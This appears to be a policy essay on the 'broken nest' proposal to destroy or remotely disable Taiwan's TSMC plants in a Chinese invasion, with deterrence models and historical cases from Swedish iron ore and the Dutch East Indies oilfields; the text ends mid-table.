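Demolition would disable the plants longest because the machines are hard to replace. According to TechCentral, ASML shipped somewhat more than 200 EUV machines to customers outside China between 2016 and May 2024, by which time each cost more than €200 million. Even if ASML shipped machines faster, replacing the hundred or so in Taiwan would take years, which is consistent with RAND's estimate that replacing the island's output would take two to five years.

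Choosing when to destroy the plants would be difficult. McKinney and Harris's automatic mechanism would destroy them at the start of an invasion, before anyone knew whether Taiwan could repel it. That makes sense if China is almost certain to win, as they believed in 2021. If Taiwan has a good chance of winning, the mechanism would needlessly destroy its most valuable industry. Yadav and Reason would wait until Taiwan was close to defeat, and they prefer disabling key machines to levelling the plants. But waiting would increase the risk that Chinese troops would reach the plants first.

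They also point out that engineers inside the plants could disable equipment regardless of what the government decided. Taiwan's leaders therefore can't fully guarantee to an invader that the plants would survive, even if they wanted to.

A few Americans have suggested that the United States could bomb the plants itself. The Wire China's *The Taiwan Debate Is Heading in a Dangerous Direction* reports that Robert O'Brien, a former national security adviser to Donald Trump, hinted that this might be necessary. McKinney says the original idea was for the United States to support a decision by Taiwan's leaders, never to act alone. An American bombing raid would also defeat the plan's purpose of keeping the United States out of the war.

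Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* (2024) made the less destructive option public in May 2024. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that ASML could remotely shut down its EUV machines, and that the company had reassured Dutch officials about this when they asked what would happen in an invasion. TechCentral, which carried the full story, reported that ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. The evidence for the remote shut-off is therefore decent but indirect.

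McKinney says Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government had practised using the switch, but Bloomberg reported only that the Netherlands had run simulations of an invasion to assess the risks. McKinney also treats the report as a sign that Taiwan and the Netherlands had adopted a version of the broken nest. A day after the story appeared, Taiwan's technology minister implied, in answer to a reporter's question, that a shut-off command could reach the machines over the internet. That answer does not necessarily mean Taiwan had adopted a policy, and the Dutch government never announced one.

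McKinney now considers a remote shut-off cleaner in some ways than demolition. It could stop all the machines at almost the same time, without the risk of an automatic device going off by accident. If Taiwan won, ASML could help TSMC restart the machines instead of building new ones. But if Taiwan lost, Beijing could try to negotiate to have them switched on again, or have its own engineers find a way round the block. The engineers could also take the machines apart and study them, which would be much harder if Taiwan had destroyed them.

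The shut-off covers only EUV machines, so it would not directly stop older plants or packaging plants. An occupier could still use those to make ordinary chips and package any advanced dies it obtained elsewhere.

China might also block the command. Fifteen undersea cables connect Taiwan to the internet, and McKinney notes that Chinese vessels had already cut the two that serve the outlying island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. China would probably combine further cuts with cyberattacks and jamming. Satellites could carry the command instead, but McKinney considers OneWeb, the network Taiwan was adopting, too easy to jam because its satellites can't pass messages to one another, and prefers Starlink or Amazon's Kuiper.

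If the machines were designed to stop whenever they lost contact with ASML, China could not keep them running by blocking the shut-off command, but a damaged cable could halt production in peacetime. Their need for maintenance is a slower safeguard. Bloomberg's sources said the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts, so blocking the command might gain China only a short period of production unless it could find parts elsewhere.

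Evacuating key staff would be harder to organise than a shut-off, but the effects could last longer. TSMC had about 73,000 employees when Yadav and Reason wrote, far too many to move during a war. Taiwan would have to identify in advance the few whose knowledge nobody else had, and hold out long enough to get them to Japan or South Korea. Losing them would reduce Taiwan's chip production just when it needed money for the war, and some might never come back.

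Chinese companies might fill some of the gaps with people they already employ. About 10% of Taiwan's expert chip workforce has moved to China, according to McKinney and Harris, although engineers who left some years ago would not know TSMC's newest processes.

Unlike demolition, evacuating engineers would help other countries replace Taiwan's lost chip output. In a 2021 interview about the original article, McKinney said that people are the key to rebuilding lost plants. Experienced engineers could speed up production in Arizona or Japan.

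Withdrawing supplier support would require no action in Taiwan, but its effect would depend on how long the embargo lasted. Yadav and Reason expect sanctions after an invasion but doubt that countries would keep them up. Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Thailand declined to join the sanctions on Russia, whose economy is far smaller than China's. China could also retaliate on a scale that Russia could not, for example by seizing some of the roughly $2.1 trillion of foreign direct investment in the country.

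The methods work best together. A shut-off could stop the leading-edge plants at once, and a lack of parts and engineers could keep them idle while the embargo held. Demolition would help most if the embargo broke down or if Chinese engineers learned to run the machines without ASML.

### Would destruction do too much harm?

In May 2023 Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, objected strongly to the idea of destroying TSMC's plants during an invasion. She said this would have a $2 trillion impact on the world economy within the first year and halt manufacturing worldwide. That month Avril Haines, then US director of national intelligence, gave a lower estimate of $600 billion to $1 trillion a year for the first few years if an invasion stopped TSMC's production, according to Taipei Times' *Invasion could cost world economy US$1tn*.

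McKinney replies that an invasion would already have done enormous damage by then. This is a good answer to the $2 trillion figure, because much of that loss would occur even if nobody destroyed the plants. The fighting would probably stop production anyway, so Taiwan's decision would only add to the time needed to restore it. If destruction added two years to the shortage, the extra cost would be between $1.2 trillion and $2 trillion, based on Haines's estimate.

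That is still a great deal of harm, so the threat has to prevent enough wars to justify it. Let *C* be the cost of a war in which the plants survive, and *H* the extra cost of destroying them. If the threat lowers the chance of an invasion from *q* to *p*, and Taiwan would carry it out, it reduces the expected harm when

(*q* − *p*)*C* > *pH*.

The threat must therefore reduce the chance of an invasion by more than the fraction *H*/(*C* + *H*). Suppose a war would cost $10 trillion, close to Bloomberg Economics' estimate, and destroying the plants would add $2 trillion. The threat would then have to reduce the chance of invasion by more than a sixth, for example from 12% to below 10%. If destroying the plants added $5 trillion instead, the threat would have to reduce the chance by more than a third.

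McKinney is right that a large *H* is not decisive, since a successful threat never has to be carried out. But if Chan and Cliff are right that losing the plants would barely affect Beijing's decision, a reduction of a sixth is a lot to expect. The calculation also favours reversible methods. A remote shut-off would remove much of the gain from capturing the plants with a smaller *H*, so it could be worth threatening even if it deterred China less.

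McKinney's other reply to Flournoy is weaker. McKinney takes the objection to mean that the United States should keep buying advanced chips from occupied Taiwan after an invasion, which would be "the exact opposite" of deterrence. Some people might want that trade to continue, and *Deterrence Gap* compares it to Russia's continued oil and gas exports during the war in Ukraine. But Flournoy could object to destroying the plants at the start of a war without wanting to trade with the occupier, because Taiwan might win or the occupation might end.

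Collins and Erickson warn that destroying the plants would lock in the worst outcome even more deeply. McKinney quotes this warning and replies that the damage should be permanent, because China would be less deterred if it could expect to reverse it. This reply succeeds as an argument about deterrence before a war, but it doesn't answer their concern about what happens if deterrence fails. Taiwan and its partners would then have lost both the plants and the option of restarting them, and they would have less to offer China in return for withdrawing.

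In the 2021 interview, McKinney said that a broken nest would mainly hurt China. This was more plausible when China could still buy TSMC's best chips. Now the leading-edge plants mainly serve American companies, and destroying them could easily hurt the United States more than China. The National Interest proposes a chip embargo as a less harmful alternative. But the United States already withholds its most advanced AI chips from China, so an embargo would add little for those chips.

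Yadav and Reason suggest that the United States would also have less reason to launch a counter-offensive once the plants were gone. They add that Beijing could claim it had tried to preserve Taiwan's industry while Taiwan's leaders chose to destroy it, which might lower morale on the island and reduce sympathy for Taiwan abroad.

The National Interest also objects that Taiwan needs chips to make missiles for its own defence. McKinney's 2024 article does not address this. The objection matters little in a short war, because a chip that left a plant on the first day would still need packaging, testing and assembly, and Taiwan would mostly fight with weapons it already had. It matters more if the war lasts many months and the plants still have power. Taiwan could prepare by stockpiling the chips its missiles need. It could also spare its older plants, many of whose chips are probably good enough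 for weapons, as long as its army held the ground around them.

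## Would the threat to destroy the plants be believed?

A threat to ruin the plants deters China only if Beijing expects Taiwan to carry it out. McKinney and Harris wrote in 2021 that Chinese leaders must "absolutely believe" it. But Taiwan would have to act when doing so helped it least, because deterrence would already have failed and the plants would be the island's main source of future income.

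### Taiwan's choice after a landing

Game theorists call this a commitment problem and model it as a game with three moves. First, Taiwan announces that it will destroy the plants if China invades. China then decides whether to invade. Finally, if China has invaded and Taiwan is losing, Taiwan's leaders decide whether to carry out the threat. The game is solved backwards from the last move because China, before deciding whether to invade, can work out what Taiwan would want to do at that point.

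By the last move, when Taiwan's leaders decide whether to destroy the plants, doing so can no longer prevent the invasion. Keeping the plants may preserve tens of thousands of jobs under occupation, and Taiwan may still have the industry if the occupation ends. The leaders could also offer intact plants in return for safe passage or milder terms. But they might want to deny China the plants out of anger, or to please countries whose support a government in exile would need. If they valued keeping the plants at 10 and destroying them at 4, they would keep them, and China, expecting this, would ignore the threat.

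In practice, Beijing couldn't be sure how Taiwan's leaders would choose. It would also have to allow for stray missiles and sabotage by engineers. Let *d* be the chance, as China sees it, that an invasion would end with the plants destroyed. Let *N* be what China expects to gain from war compared with waiting, leaving the plants aside. Finally, let *M* be what working plants would be worth to China and *X* the extra harm it would suffer from their destruction. China does better by invading if

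*N* + (1 − *d*)*M* − *dX* > 0.

Suppose that *M* is 5 and *X* is 1. If war would otherwise leave China worse off by 3 (*N* = −3), a chance of destruction above one third is enough to deter China. If war and waiting are otherwise equally good (*N* = 0), the chance has to exceed five sixths. If war would otherwise leave China better off by 2 (*N* = 2), even certain destruction would not deter it.

In a December 2021 interview, McKinney said the broken nest could work only if the destruction of the plants and the plan's other punishments were "absolutely assured". But a less certain threat could deter Beijing if it has little other reason to attack, and even a certain one would fail if it has strong reasons.

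### Tying Taiwan's hands

An automatic device would take the final decision away from Taiwan's leaders, but it could go off by mistake and destroy the island's chip industry without an attack. If the chance of an accident were 1% a year, it would be nearly 10% over a decade, about as long as McKinney and Harris hoped their plan would keep the peace. Taiwan would also have to convince Beijing that the device worked without revealing how to disable it.

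McKinney and Harris propose having someone confirm the invasion first. This makes a false alarm less likely, but it gives that person the choice that the device was supposed to remove. In the sequel to *The Dark Forest*, the novel that inspired McKinney, aliens attack as soon as control of a deterrent switch passes to someone they judge unwilling to use it.

McKinney and Harris also suggested that Taiwan's leaders declare in advance that they would never let an adversary take control of the industry. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1994 that leaders who back down from a public threat lose support at home. In the example above, a penalty of 7 for breaking the pledge would reduce the value of keeping the plants from 10 to 3, so destroying them, at 4, would be the better choice.

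But this penalty might disappear after a conquest. An occupied Taiwan would probably have no free elections in which to punish its former leaders, and many voters might be glad the leaders had broken their promise. The pledge would hurt the leaders politically years earlier, when they told the public that they were prepared to destroy the country's most important company.

Another way to make the threat more believable is to let foreigners carry it out. McKinney argues that involving ASML and the Dutch government in a remote shut-off adds credibility. Neither would live under occupation, and they could in principle reverse the shut-off, so they might find it easier to act than Taiwan's leaders would. But the Dutch government would risk Chinese retaliation, and ASML would be disabling machines at one of its largest customers. Taiwan also couldn't force them to act or stop them from acting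 too early.

An American threat has a similar weakness, because American companies are the main customers of the leading-edge plants. It would become more believable as TSMC's Arizona site grew and the United States had less to lose.

### What officials and TSMC's leaders have said

TSMC's leaders have argued that an invader could not use the plants, but they have not offered to destroy them. Mark Liu said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the plants unable to operate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan Will Defend TSMC From US Bombing*, he thought they would stop, without any need for explosives, once they lost their real-time connections with the outside world.

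In October 2022 TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, told the American programme *60 Minutes* that war would destroy everything. According to the Taiwanese broadcaster PTS, he thought the company's importance might restrain an attacker whose priority was economic well-being. The Taipei Times left out this condition and reported him as saying that China would not attack because TSMC was there.

Taiwan's government took a similar line that month. On October 12 Chen Ming-tong, the security chief, told legislators that nobody needed to destroy the plants. Even if China seized the "golden hen", he said, it could not lay golden eggs, according to Bloomberg's *No need to blow up TSMC in China war*. One advantage of this warning over a threat of demolition is that Taiwan's leaders would not have to act after an invasion to make it come true, as long as foreign suppliers kept up their embargo. Chiu Kuo-cheng,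 then defence minister, said the same day that the military's war games included no evacuation of TSMC's engineers, according to Taiwan News.

Chiu went further on May 8, 2023, after the American congressman Seth Moulton spoke of blowing up TSMC. Chiu said the armed forces were responsible for defending Taiwan's strategic resources and would not tolerate anyone bombing them, Taiwan News reported. Hioe (2023), in the Taiwanese magazine *New Bloom*, pointed out that an American strike on the plants would be an act of war. Chiu was responding to talk of American bombing, but his answer also makes it harder to believe that Taiwan would destroy the plants itself.

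Taiwan's technology minister came closer to making a threat in May 2024 when he answered a question about a remote shut-off, but he had just taken office.

In the United States, support for destroying the plants has come mostly from people who could not commit the government to it. In October 2022, Bloomberg reported that some former officials wanted Washington to tell China it would destroy the plants if China occupied Taiwan, but that there were no plans to consider this. One former Pentagon official had urged President Biden to prepare to bomb them, according to Gizmodo. When Robert O'Brien hinted in March 2023 at destroying the plants, he had been out of office for two years.

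Moulton spoke in early May 2023 at a conference of the Milken Institute, a California think tank. He said that the United States should make it "very clear" to China that it would blow up TSMC if China invaded. He added that this was an example of what policymakers were debating, not necessarily the best strategy.

Elbridge Colby had made similar remarks by January 2025, before he became the Pentagon's head of policy, so they did not commit the government.

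When McKinney reviewed the debate in December 2024, no government had announced a policy of destroying or disabling the plants. In July 2026, Taiwan promised to work to keep TSMC's best technology on the island, a promise that would be awkward to combine with a threat to destroy that technology.

Taiwan could make a secret plan to destroy the plants and tell Beijing about it privately. Its leaders would avoid a public argument, but they wouldn't face the pressure to follow through that a public pledge is meant to create.

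### How the idea became an American plot

In Taiwan, the broken nest proposal is probably best known as the claim that the United States plans to blow up TSMC. Robbins (2023), in *China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips*, describes China-linked sources flooding social media with messages about this, including claims that the United States was trying to "hollow out" the company. McKinney says the messages almost never mentioned that the destruction would follow a Chinese invasion. They also left out that McKinney and Harris wanted Taiwan's leaders to make the decision.

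Chinese officials were openly involved from the beginning. The Taiwan Affairs Office published its rebuttal in December 2021 under a headline to the effect that American scholars were inciting Taiwan's governing party to destroy TSMC to prevent unification by force. The headline was hostile but fairly close to what McKinney and Harris had proposed. The rebuttal quoted the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has extensive business interests on the mainland. McKinney cites a 2019 *Financial Times* report that the office called the newspaper every day to coordinate its coverage, which the owner denied.

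The evidence about who ran the later social media campaign is less direct. McKinney cites a December 2022 study of foreign influence on Taiwan's elections that year to link the campaign to Chinese sources. Robbins compares it to campaigns by secret propaganda units of China's military. The resemblance is reason to suspect those units but does not prove they organised the campaign. Chinese officials clearly promoted the story, but it is less certain that one organisation directed the whole campaign.

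Moulton's remarks revived the story. A clip of them spread on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, with a title about bombing TSMC to contain the mainland, according to FTV News' *Congressman's 'bomb TSMC' remarks taken out of context* (2023). The clip left out his statement that he was not promoting the idea. Taiwan's premier, Chen Chien-jen, said someone had edited it to mislead viewers and noted that Chinese state media have accounts on Douyin. A legislator from the governing party called it "cognitive warfare". Hung Mong-kai, a legislator from the opposition Kuomintang, objected to the idea itself, saying it made owning a precious jade sound like a crime.

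Some of the distortion came from ordinary reporting in Taiwan. Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that the Biden administration's war-gaming had considered evacuating engineers, and that only former officials favoured destroying the plants. Taiwan News wrote that Bloomberg had reported a White House contingency plan to do both. The exaggerated version reached Taiwan's parliament months before Moulton spoke, when a Kuomintang legislator asked Chen Ming-tong about an American military plan to destroy the plants.

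McKinney thinks the campaign "seemed to work" because senior Taiwanese leaders denounced the supposed American plot. This is weak evidence, because Chiu was answering a real remark by a member of Congress and would have had good reason to reject it even without Chinese propaganda. Nobody seems to have published a survey of how the campaign changed Taiwanese opinion.

Some evidence helps explain why the idea was unpopular. *60 Minutes* reported in October 2022 that most people in Taiwan did not expect an invasion soon, and PTS named the chip industry as a big reason. People are unlikely to welcome a plan to blow up plants they think protect them. Hioe also expected the opposition to use the idea against President Tsai's government. The more the public sees demolition as an American scheme, the harder it would be for a Taiwanese leader to adopt it.

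### Chan and Cliff on the threat

Eric Chan of the US Air Force debated McKinney and Harris on an Army War College podcast in March 2022. Chan argued that their plan might have deterred earlier Chinese leaders but would not deter Xi Jinping. Xi had accepted economic damage to tighten control over Hong Kong and to rein in technology and private education companies, so Chan expected him to accept the loss of Taiwan's chips. Chan thought that in a long war Xi would worry much more about food and fuel than about chips.

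McKinney replied that the Communist Party bases its right to rule largely on promises of prosperity, which it could not keep without a reliable supply of chips. Harris cited a report in *The New York Times* that American intelligence officials believed Xi was worried about access to Taiwan's chips. Chan said Beijing had already taken the loss of these chips into account when weighing a war.

Xi's crackdowns are only limited evidence for Chan's view. They show that he will sacrifice some growth for political control, but they harmed China far less than a war over Taiwan would. Harris's evidence is also weaker than it was in 2022, because China now expects to do without TSMC's best chips anyway.

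Chan also warned that any Taiwanese leader who supported destroying the plants would suffer serious political damage, and that military plans should not ignore such realities. McKinney and Harris had conceded that the Taiwanese would have "grave concerns" and that making the threat credible would be a major challenge. They thought it might still be easier than convincing Beijing that the United States would risk a great-power war. That may be true if China attacks only Taiwan, but if it also strikes American bases at the start, as Bloomberg Economics thinks it might, an American president would find it much easier to decide to fight.

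Chan expected the fighting to damage the plants whether or not Taiwan planned to destroy them. TSMC's headquarters in Hsinchu is only about seven miles from a likely landing area. Harris answered that the plan would replace a chance of accidental damage with "guaranteed disablement". But Taiwan can't offer a guarantee if Beijing doubts that Taiwan's leaders would act. Suppose Beijing thinks war has a 60% chance of ruining the plants, and that there is a 25% chance Taiwan would destroy any that survived. The threat then raises the chance of destruction only from 60% to 70%.

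Harris described Taiwan's chip industry as a commitment device "to keep the free world in". The plan to destroy the plants would turn it into a device to keep China out, and the two purposes conflict. If other countries expected Taiwan to destroy the plants as soon as Chinese troops landed, they would have no chip supply to save by fighting. A related objection in The National Interest is that Taiwan's importance rests partly on its place in the chip industry. Waiting until Taiwan was close to defeat, as Yadav and Reason suggest, would avoid some of this conflict.

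Roger Cliff criticised McKinney and Harris for treating China as a single rational actor that weighs material gains and losses for the whole country. Cliff argues that Chinese leaders care most about staying in power and would accept almost any loss to prevent Taiwan from being permanently lost. If so, even a threat they fully believed would fail to deter an invasion in the crisis when Taiwan most needed it to.

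Taiwan's president, legislature and generals might disagree with each other or with TSMC's managers about destroying the plants, and Beijing would have to guess whose view would prevail.

Chan wanted the United States to threaten a major war in which China would lose much of its navy and rocket force as well as its fuel and food imports. Harris objected that this amounted to threatening a third world war. Cliff agreed that threatening the survival of China's government would risk dangerous escalation, and said the United States should concentrate on being able to defeat an invasion. Carrying out that threat would be less drastic, and Taiwan would not have to destroy anything it wanted to keep.

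### When there is no clear invasion

China could also put pressure on Taiwan without landing troops. If Beijing believed that an invasion would destroy the plants, it would have more reason to do this, because it might gain the plants in working order that way.

A device triggered only by a landing would never go off in a blockade. Taiwan could also threaten to destroy the plants in response to a blockade, but then China could cause their destruction simply by stopping ships. Destroying the plants would also give other countries less reason to break the blockade, since there would be no chip exports left to restore.

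Gradual coercion is even harder to deter by threatening to destroy the plants. Suppose Taiwan loses 2 units of value each time it gives in to a Chinese demand, and would lose 10 by destroying the plants. No single demand would justify destroying them, but after giving in to five, Taiwan would have lost as much as if it had.

In the Global Taiwan Institute's *TSMC*, Chan proposed a smaller threat for cases such as China sending fishing boats and dredgers to harass Taiwan's outlying islands. Taiwan could respond by quietly delaying TSMC's $2.8 billion expansion of its plant in Nanjing or slowing down chip exports to China. This "silicon dagger", as Chan called it, is easier to believe because these measures would do Taiwan little harm and Taiwan could repeat or reverse them. But the Nanjing expansion was for 28 nm chips, and China has since greatly expanded its own production of such mature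 chips, so a delay would now hurt it less.

*Silicon Hegemon* (Collins and Erickson, 2023) describes how pressure could lead to a takeover without an invasion. The scenario begins in May 2027 with intermittent live-fire exercises around Taiwan. Xi personally assures TSMC's suppliers and customers that their shipments are safe, but China makes ships and aircraft bound for the island stop for inspection. Insurers warn shipping companies to stay away, food and fuel run low, and more people in Taiwan call for accommodation with Beijing. The White House refuses to send military ships and aircraft through the exercise zones.

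On August 1, Chinese state-backed investors offer to buy 51% of TSMC. The company's market value has fallen from $700 billion to $300 billion, so the stake would cost about $153 billion instead of $357 billion. In return, Beijing promises to protect traffic to and from Taiwan once the sale is complete. If Taiwan refuses, the exercises may go on for weeks or months.

Collins and Erickson call this scenario unlikely but dangerous enough to prepare for. It contains no obvious moment to destroy the plants. Destroying them during the first exercises would be a wild overreaction, and by August they would be Taiwan's best way to pay for its recovery.

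Proposed legal defences would apply to a sale of shares, which is a much clearer event than the start of an invasion. Taiwan's government could hold a "golden share" that let it veto any takeover. TSMC could give employees shares or options that became void if China gained control, so staff would lose money from a sale. American authorities could try to invalidate coerced purchases, since American investors own a large part of the company. In an earlier case of government resistance, a Chinese state-backed company's 2015 bids for stakes in three Taiwanese packaging and testing firms fell through after Taiwan began an intensive security review.

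These measures would cost far less than destroying the plants, so Taiwan would be more willing to use them. But a golden share protects TSMC only while the government that holds it can resist. In the scenario, China is trying to coerce that government, which could decide not to use its veto. Beijing would find it harder to prevent American courts from acting, though those courts might have trouble enforcing their orders in Taiwan.

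A negotiated surrender, as in the peaceful scenario of RAND's exercise, would create the same problem for any plan to destroy the plants. Beijing could demand the removal of any demolition devices as one of its first conditions, and Taiwan's negotiators would want the plants intact to trade for better terms. If the talks took place after a landing, Taiwan's government might order whoever controlled the devices not to set them off.

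## Earlier attempts to keep industry from an invader by destroying it

Governments threatened to destroy valuable industries to keep invaders out long before Taiwan made advanced chips. McKinney and Harris cite Sweden, which threatened to destroy its iron mines if Germany invaded during the Second World War. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, threatened to destroy its oilfields, but Japan invaded anyway. Germany could still buy Swedish ore, while Japan had already lost its oil supply when it attacked.

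### Sweden's iron ore

German steelmakers wanted Swedish ore because of its high iron content. It took less coke, labour and furnace space to smelt than poorer ore, which saved Germany about two million tons of coal a year. McKinney and Harris write that Sweden threatened "selective scorched earth" at the mines as part of its strategy to deter Nazi Germany. Their one sentence on this cites *A test of neutrality* (1960), an article by the Swedish diplomat Hägglöf. They don't explain how Sweden made the threat or whether Germany's leaders believed it.

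Germany never invaded Sweden, so Sweden never had to destroy the mines. But Germany had other reasons to stay out. Sweden sold it the ore and let German troops cross Swedish territory to Norway and Finland. German companies also had significant influence in Swedish iron mining, according to the US National Archives' *Holocaust-Era Assets*. In April 1940 Germany occupied Norway, gaining control of Narvik, the ice-free port through which much of the ore travelled in winter. After that, invading Sweden would have put at risk ore that Germany was already getting.

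An example with made-up numbers shows how the threat and the trade could have worked together. Suppose buying the ore was worth 8 a year to Germany after paying for it. Owning the mines would be worth 10 if they were intact and 2 if Sweden had wrecked them, and conquering and holding Sweden would cost 1. Seizing intact mines would then bring Germany 9, more than trade, but seizing wrecked mines would bring only 1, so the threat to wreck them would keep Germany out. If Sweden stopped selling, however, peace would bring Germany no ore, and it would do better by invading even if it expected to find the mines in ruins.

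The threat would also be unnecessary if fighting reduced Germany's gain from conquest by 3 instead of 1. Even intact mines would then bring Germany only 7, so trade alone would keep the peace. The threat may have deterred Germany, but trade alone or German commitments elsewhere could also explain why it didn't invade. To show that the threat mattered, a historian would need German records in which someone counted the loss of the mines as a reason not to attack, and McKinney and Harris cite none.

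This problem affects any search for successful deterrence, because a success leaves a record much like that of a country nobody meant to attack, while a failure leaves a war to study. A list of known cases will therefore probably contain too many failures. Listing countries that made threats and stayed at peace would include some whose threats had no effect.

Sweden also had to worry about Britain. In April 1939 British trade envoys warned the Swedes that Britain might have to destroy the mines in a war, according to the military history website Weapons and Warfare. British officials greatly exaggerated the ore's importance, predicting that German production would stop within months or even weeks without it. That winter, Britain was interested in helping Finland against the Soviet Union partly because it wanted to occupy the mines. Germany's need for the ore thus gave Britain a reason to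 consider attacking Sweden's mines, much as some Americans later suggested bombing TSMC.

### A public threat to burn the oil

The threat in the Dutch East Indies is much better documented. Japan produced only about a tenth of the oil it needed. According to de Vries's *The Battle for Oil in the Dutch East Indies*, 53% of Japan's oil imports in 1939 came from the United States and 38% from the Indies. After Germany occupied the Netherlands in May 1940, the colony could expect no help from home, and Japan demanded a larger share of the colony's oil.

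American leaders discussed an idea very like the broken nest on July 19, 1940, when President Roosevelt met several advisers to consider an oil embargo against Japan. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, objected that an embargo would cause Japan to make war on Britain. The group then discussed whether the oil wells in the Indies could be disabled so that Japan would have no reason to fight for them. *Japan's Search for Oil*, a chapter of *Oil & War*, quotes Secretary of War Henry Stimson's record of the exchange. The meeting ended without a decision.

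The colony announced its own plans a month later. An army spokesman said it was ready to blow up its oil installations if Japan attacked, and that in a few minutes it could do damage that would take an invader more than a year to repair, according to the Northern Advocate's *Indies Ready To Blow Up Oil Stocks If Japan Invades* (1940). He pointed out that Japan depended on this oil, so the statement was clearly meant as a deterrent.

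Preparations were under way by October 1940, when Eccles (1940) reported that an American-owned company near Palembang, on Sumatra, had begun to seal its least productive wells with cement. It was preparing to seal others, though there were about 500 of them. In November 1941, two weeks before the war, the general in charge of civil mobilisation said the enemy would not have the slightest chance of upsetting the plans to destroy the oilfields, according to the Otago Daily Times's *Pacific Crisis* (1941). Japan's government can hardly have missed these warnings, since newspapers as far away as New Zealand printed them.

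Japan did not attack in 1940, although Germany urged it to move into the Indies. Japan instead sent negotiators to buy more oil and bought as much American fuel as it could. The talks with the Dutch failed in June 1941, according to JACAR, an online archive of Japanese government records. That summer Japan moved into southern Indochina and the United States froze its assets. American officials approved no more licences for oil shipments, although Roosevelt did not announce a complete oil embargo. Britain and the Dutch government in exile also cut off trade.

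Several American officials had predicted Japan's response to an oil embargo. The State Department's Asia experts had concluded as early as 1938 that it would force Japan to seize Southeast Asia's oil. Roosevelt wrote to his wife in November 1940 that stopping oil shipments might drive Japan to attack the Indies. US Navy analysts also warned that an embargo would probably lead to an early attack on Malaya and the Indies.

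The threat to destroy the oilfields was in place the whole time, yet Japan did not attack during the year or so when it could still buy oil. It attacked about four months after losing its supply, which suggests that the embargo contributed to the decision. But Germany had also invaded the Soviet Union, which made an attack on Japan from the north less likely, and American forces in the region were growing. Japan had also used the year to build up its stocks and plan the campaign. One case can't separate these causes, but it shows that a public and well-prepared threat of demolition may fail to stop a country that has lost its supply.

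### Why Japan attacked anyway

In early 1941, a study by Japan's War Ministry predicted acute fuel shortages by the third year if Japan went to war that spring. If Japan stayed at peace but lost its trade with the United States and Britain, the shortage would be a "fatal blow". The study concluded that Japan would be better off fighting, even though a war of more than two years would bring extreme hardship.

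The embargo set a time limit on the second possibility. On July 29, 1941, the Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) estimated that, not counting military stocks, Japan would need new supplies of heavy oil in about six weeks, ordinary gasoline in two and a half months and aviation gasoline in one to five months. If the Western powers and the Indies ended trade with Japan, the board wrote, Japan would have to take these materials by force within those periods.

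In early September the board's president, Teiichi Suzuki, told an Imperial Conference, a meeting of Japan's leaders before the emperor, that the country would run out of liquid fuel by the following June or July. He estimated in *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference* (1941) that if Japan secured the key points in the south within three or four months, it could get some oil, rubber and metals in about six months and make full use of them after two years. The conference decided to keep negotiating but be ready for war by the end of October, according to JACAR's *The 6th Imperial Conference*.

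Suzuki did not mention demolition, so it's unclear whether the two-year estimate allowed for it. On these figures, without war, Japan would have run short after nine or ten months and stayed short for as long as the embargo lasted. With war and undamaged oilfields, some oil would have arrived before the stocks ran out. If demolition had delayed that oil by a further year, as the Dutch army had promised, Japan would have faced roughly nine months of severe shortage before any arrived, which would have made the war much harder to fight. Yet Japanese leaders could still have expected to end that shortage by their own efforts, whereas waiting gave them no way to end the shortage caused by the embargo.

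The United States might have lifted the embargo if Japan had given up some of its aims. In October the Liaison Conference's *Conclusions Reached After Study* (1941), the record of a meeting between the government and the military command, noted that Washington would not approve an agreement until Japanese troops left China and French Indochina. The participants saw no hope of achieving their own demands soon. Waiting was so damaging to them partly because they refused to consider withdrawal.

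Japan's leaders also thought their military chances were getting worse. The conference estimated that Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Indies had grown by a little over 10% in two months, and that about 4,000 more soldiers were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya each month. It concluded that Japan should start the war by early December. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, had told the emperor in September that war might ruin the country but that it was doomed without one.

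By the reasoning applied earlier to China, Japan stood to lose so much by holding back that damage to part of the oil industry it wanted could not make peace look better. To limit that damage, its leaders ordered troops to take the main oil centres quickly and intact, and prepared to send engineers after them. But they did not let the risk of demolition decide the whole campaign. A surprise attack on the Indies in December would have given them the best chance of getting oil at once. The high command chose to take the British and American bases on the way first, which gave the Dutch two more months to prepare.

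### The demolitions at Palembang

The Dutch carried out much of what they had threatened. In January 1942 Japanese forces took Tarakan, an oil island off Borneo, and Balikpapan, a refinery town on Borneo's coast, where the Dutch destroyed the refinery. The largest prize was Palembang, which had two refineries on opposite banks of a river. Pladjoe, owned by Shell's Dutch subsidiary, handled half of the colony's oil, and Soengei Gerong belonged to an American company.

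Japan tried to reach the refineries before the demolition teams could act. On February 14 its aircraft began dropping paratroopers, nearly 600 in all. Some of the planes were captured Lockheed Hudsons that still had British and Australian markings, which confused the defenders. About a hundred paratroopers landed near the refineries and took the one at Pladjoe almost without a fight. Dutch and British reinforcements retook it that afternoon but could not hold it for long because a Japanese fleet was approaching.

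De Vries recounts that the oil companies had persuaded the army to plan only limited destruction at the Pladjoe refinery and leave the main installation intact. The local commander, Lieutenant Colonel Vogelesang, wanted to delay destroying the refineries as long as possible, and the order came from the colonial capital in the middle of the night. In the rush, the Dutch left the Pladjoe refinery and its huge storage tanks undamaged. The Japanese put out the fires and disarmed most of the explosive charges. At Soengei Gerong, Dutch troops held off the attackers long enough to destroy about 80% of the refinery with delayed charges.

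Vogelesang's hesitation illustrates the commitment problem described earlier, and the loss of Pladjoe shows the danger in Yadav and Reason's advice to wait until Taiwan is close to defeat.

The oil companies' concern was reasonable, however, because Japan's occupation lasted only three and a half years. In 1946 Shell's subsidiary regained control of Pladjoe in a deal with the Indonesian governor, and Shell was one of the first two companies to reinvest in Indonesia after the war. Complete destruction might have denied Japan more fuel, but it would have left Shell with less to recover.

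### How quickly the oil came back

*The road to drain or gain* (van de Water, 2023), a doctoral thesis on Dutch investment in the colony, has the best figures for the colony as a whole. It puts 1943 output at 90% of the 1938 level, which makes the prewar figure about 7.2 million tons.

| Period | Oil output | Share of 1938 output |
|---|---|---|
| 1938, before the attack | About 7.2 million tons | 100% |
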